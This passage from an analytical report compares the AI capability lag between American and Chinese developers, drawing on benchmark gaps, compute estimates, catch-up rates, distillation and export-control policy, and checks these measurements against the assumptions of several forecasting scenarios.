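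In more recent comparisons, the size of the lag depends on what is measured. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60 on the index used there, against 51 for GLM-5.2. On practical use, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it drew attention in January 2025 by coming close to OpenAI on some tests.

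### What public releases leave out

All these figures are based on release dates, but the simulations concern the systems developers have internally. If the leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it and the follower releases its model immediately, a public lag of four months corresponds to an actual lag of seven. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so the most capable system at a given time may not be publicly available.

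The follower can hold models back too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models proprietary. An estimate based on open-weight models would then overstate China's lag.

Test scores can also overstate the follower's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that a model trained on a stronger model's outputs may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the net effect of these errors. Delayed releases by the leader and inflated scores for the follower both make the lag look shorter than it is. Chinese secrecy has the opposite effect, but it probably matters less for now, since China's best-known models have mostly been open.

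### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five American developers at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The shares in the last column assume that 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide, the range in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | Median | 90 per cent interval | Share of the world's running AI compute |
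|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4–5% |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot between companies. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how researchers used this and Nvidia's sales to estimate how many chips OpenAI had. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending is nearly the same. The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. Anthropic's reported spending was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which would suggest a smaller fleet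 unless its chips were cheaper or mostly arrived late in the year. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab rather than to advertising, recommendations and cloud customers.

AI 2027 gave OpenBrain 14 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and 20 per cent in August 2027. So far that trajectory looks about right for OpenAI. Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, and the industry had sold about 20 million by then. If OpenAI keeps quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock triples, its share will reach 19 to 26 per cent by the end of 2027. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach the low double digits in gigawatts during 2027, compared with about 10 gigawatts for Dean's leading company.

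OpenBrain's margin over other American companies is harder to defend, because the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in research compute was also probably smaller than the gap in total compute shown in the table, because OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, whereas Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training.

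### How much compute does China have?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's share is larger when measured in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Europe 2031's compute forecast, written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts it at about 11 per cent by that measure.

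ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has the most complete count. It puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, from four sources:

- about 1,030,000 rented remotely, mostly in South-East Asia
- about 900,000 from Chinese chipmakers, chiefly Huawei
- about 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies
- about 450,000 smuggled in

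This is about 14 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analysis also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute China's AI industry would need for its work. The two analysts worked separately, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork, so the agreement may be luck.

Smuggling and remote rental are the least reliable parts of the count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled compute higher, at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. It's also unclear how well Chinese developers can use rented chips abroad to train large models. Chinese chips may also fall short of their rated performance.

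AI 2027 gives China 12 or 13 per cent, which agrees well with ChinaTalk's total. But a single Chinese company probably has much less than DeepCent. DeepCent's 6 per cent in mid-2026 would require more than 40 per cent of China's current total, and the merger that gives it those chips in the story doesn't seem to have happened.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so there is no comparable estimate for Chinese ones, though spending gives a hint. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. ByteDance and Alibaba have far more chips than either of those two, but they also use those chips to run large businesses.

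### Why catching up can be faster than leading

A developer pursuing a new capability doesn't know which methods will work, or whether any will, but its followers know that the goal is achievable and can put all their effort into it. Spillover from the leader saves them further work. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers followed within months. DeepSeek's R1 probably took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

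In December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated that the training compute needed to reach an already known level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate concerns catching up, so it doesn't mean that the leader's own algorithms improve at that rate. If followers train on the leader's outputs, some of the apparent gain comes from the leader's work.

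The choice of models matters too. In July 2025, Grok 4 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored less than 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute to train. A trend fitted to such data depends on which developers were efficient and on speculative compute estimates for closed models.

Still, recent Chinese progress seems to come mostly from better methods and data. The May 2025 version of R1 took about 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 142. Eight months later, Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 and scored 148. GPT-5, which was slightly better than Kimi K2.5, probably took about eleven times as many operations.

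The MIRI estimate can be used to calculate a lag. A follower that trains its models with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model once better methods and its own additional compute together make up the tenfold difference.

| Compute needed for a known result falls each year by | Delay if the follower's compute stays fixed | Delay if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
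| 3 times | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

The last two rows give delays of five to ten months, close to the measured lag of five to eight months. The first two rows, which use the older and newer estimates of overall algorithmic progress from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mostly give delays longer than those measured. A fast catch-up rate therefore fits the Chinese data better, but the calculation is too simple to confirm a particular rate.

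### Do developers with less compute gain more?

A more efficient method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both become ten times as efficient, the leader can still train a model ten times as large. Epoch AI applies this test to three ways such a follower might keep up.

The first way for the follower to catch up is to innovate faster. A shortage of chips pushes developers to use them more efficiently, and DeepSeek has invented some widely admired methods. But AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, so the leader, with more compute, can test more ideas. Some inventions also help more at larger scales. The richest developers can pay for the best researchers, and junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI concludes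 that innovation probably favours the leader.

Copying the leader's methods saves the follower much of the cost of research, but the leader can also copy, especially from rivals that publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the research.

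The most promising route to catching up is distillation, which now means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It doesn't take much data. Developers used about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) to distill R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy, but Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, without closing it.

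Distillation has limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with almost as many active parameters, the score on a hard mathematics test fell only from 80 to 73 per cent, but it fell to 29 per cent in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial and error as well, which a follower has to run itself. The leader can also prevent followers from distilling its best models by keeping them private.

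Since August 2025, the best American score has risen by about 13 points a year, so a follower 8 points behind must also gain 13 a year to keep the gap steady. With a tenth of the compute, it would gain about 4 points a year from its own research under the equation in Run 2. The spillover in Gan's simulation, which closes 10.6 per cent of the gap a month, would add about 10 points a year, slightly more than the follower needs to keep up. The fastest imitation rate in Sytsma's range, 30 per cent of the gap a year, would add only 2.4 points, and the follower would quickly fall further behind.

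The observed gap has grown by only about a point in seven months, so Gan's rate fits much better. This doesn't fairly test Sytsma's whole model, because productivity across an economy may spread more slowly than the ability to build a good chatbot. Gan's rate also comes from a period when leaders sold access to most of their best models, and the rate could fall sharply if they stopped.

### Could policy secure a lead of one to two years?

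Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States can make catching up much harder and may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if policymakers act soon. It says American models are now at least several months ahead, and that Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation using fraudulent accounts.

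The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has stopped most smuggling, cut off China's access to rented chips abroad and made distillation harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China doesn't get the capabilities of a 2028 model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes remain and the United States may even have loosened its controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

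Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with Chinese developers, has accused three of them of distilling Claude, and would benefit commercially from most of the policies it recommends. The paper gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months. Its strongest evidence is about chips, including an outside forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

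The range isn't absurd, however. In the table of delays above, a follower with a tenth of the compute is 13 to 25 months behind if the compute needed to reproduce a known result falls only threefold each year. To slow the fall to that rate, the United States would have to stop nearly all the shortcuts that help followers catch up, including ones it can hardly control, such as published research and people changing jobs. With a tenfold yearly fall, the lag reaches a year only if the follower's compute also stops growing.

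Stricter controls could still greatly reduce China's chip supply, since smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's total. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to restrict rented access, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper.

Epoch AI is more cautious and does not forecast the gap in months. It thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and could widen, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may produce more of its own chips. It also expects AI research assistants to favour developers with more compute, and Anthropic makes the same argument. If they are right, a catch-up rate measured in 2025 and 2026 will overstate how fast the follower catches up during takeoff.

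### The inputs side by side

The last column gives the effect on the leader's simulated lead if the assumption is wrong in the direction the evidence suggests.

| Input | Value assumed | Value measured | Effect on the simulated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's lag | AI 2027: 6 months in mid-2026, 2 after the theft; Gan: 6 months | 4 to 8 months between released models | Too short if the leader's unreleased models are further ahead |
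| Second American developer's lag | AI 2027: 3 to 9 months; Veld: 1 month | About 2 months or less | Too long in AI 2027 |
| Leading developer's share of compute | AI 2027: 14% in mid-2026 | 11 to 15% at the end of 2025 | Little effect |
| China's share of compute | AI 2027: 12 to 13% | About 5% owned; about 14% with smuggled and rented chips (range 9 to 24%) | Little effect now; too short if controls cut off smuggled and rented chips |
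| Largest Chinese developer's share | AI 2027: 6% in mid-2026, 10% in August 2027 | No direct estimate; no merger so far | Probably too short |
| Catch-up in separate runs of a one-developer model | None | Compute for known results falls 16 to 60 times a year | Too long |
| Catch-up in Gan's model | 10.6% of the gap a month | Roughly consistent with a steady 8-point gap | Too short if leaders stop selling their best models |
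| Catch-up in Sytsma's model | At most 30% of the technology gap a year | Faster for AI models; unknown for whole economies | Too long, if economies copy as fast as AI developers |
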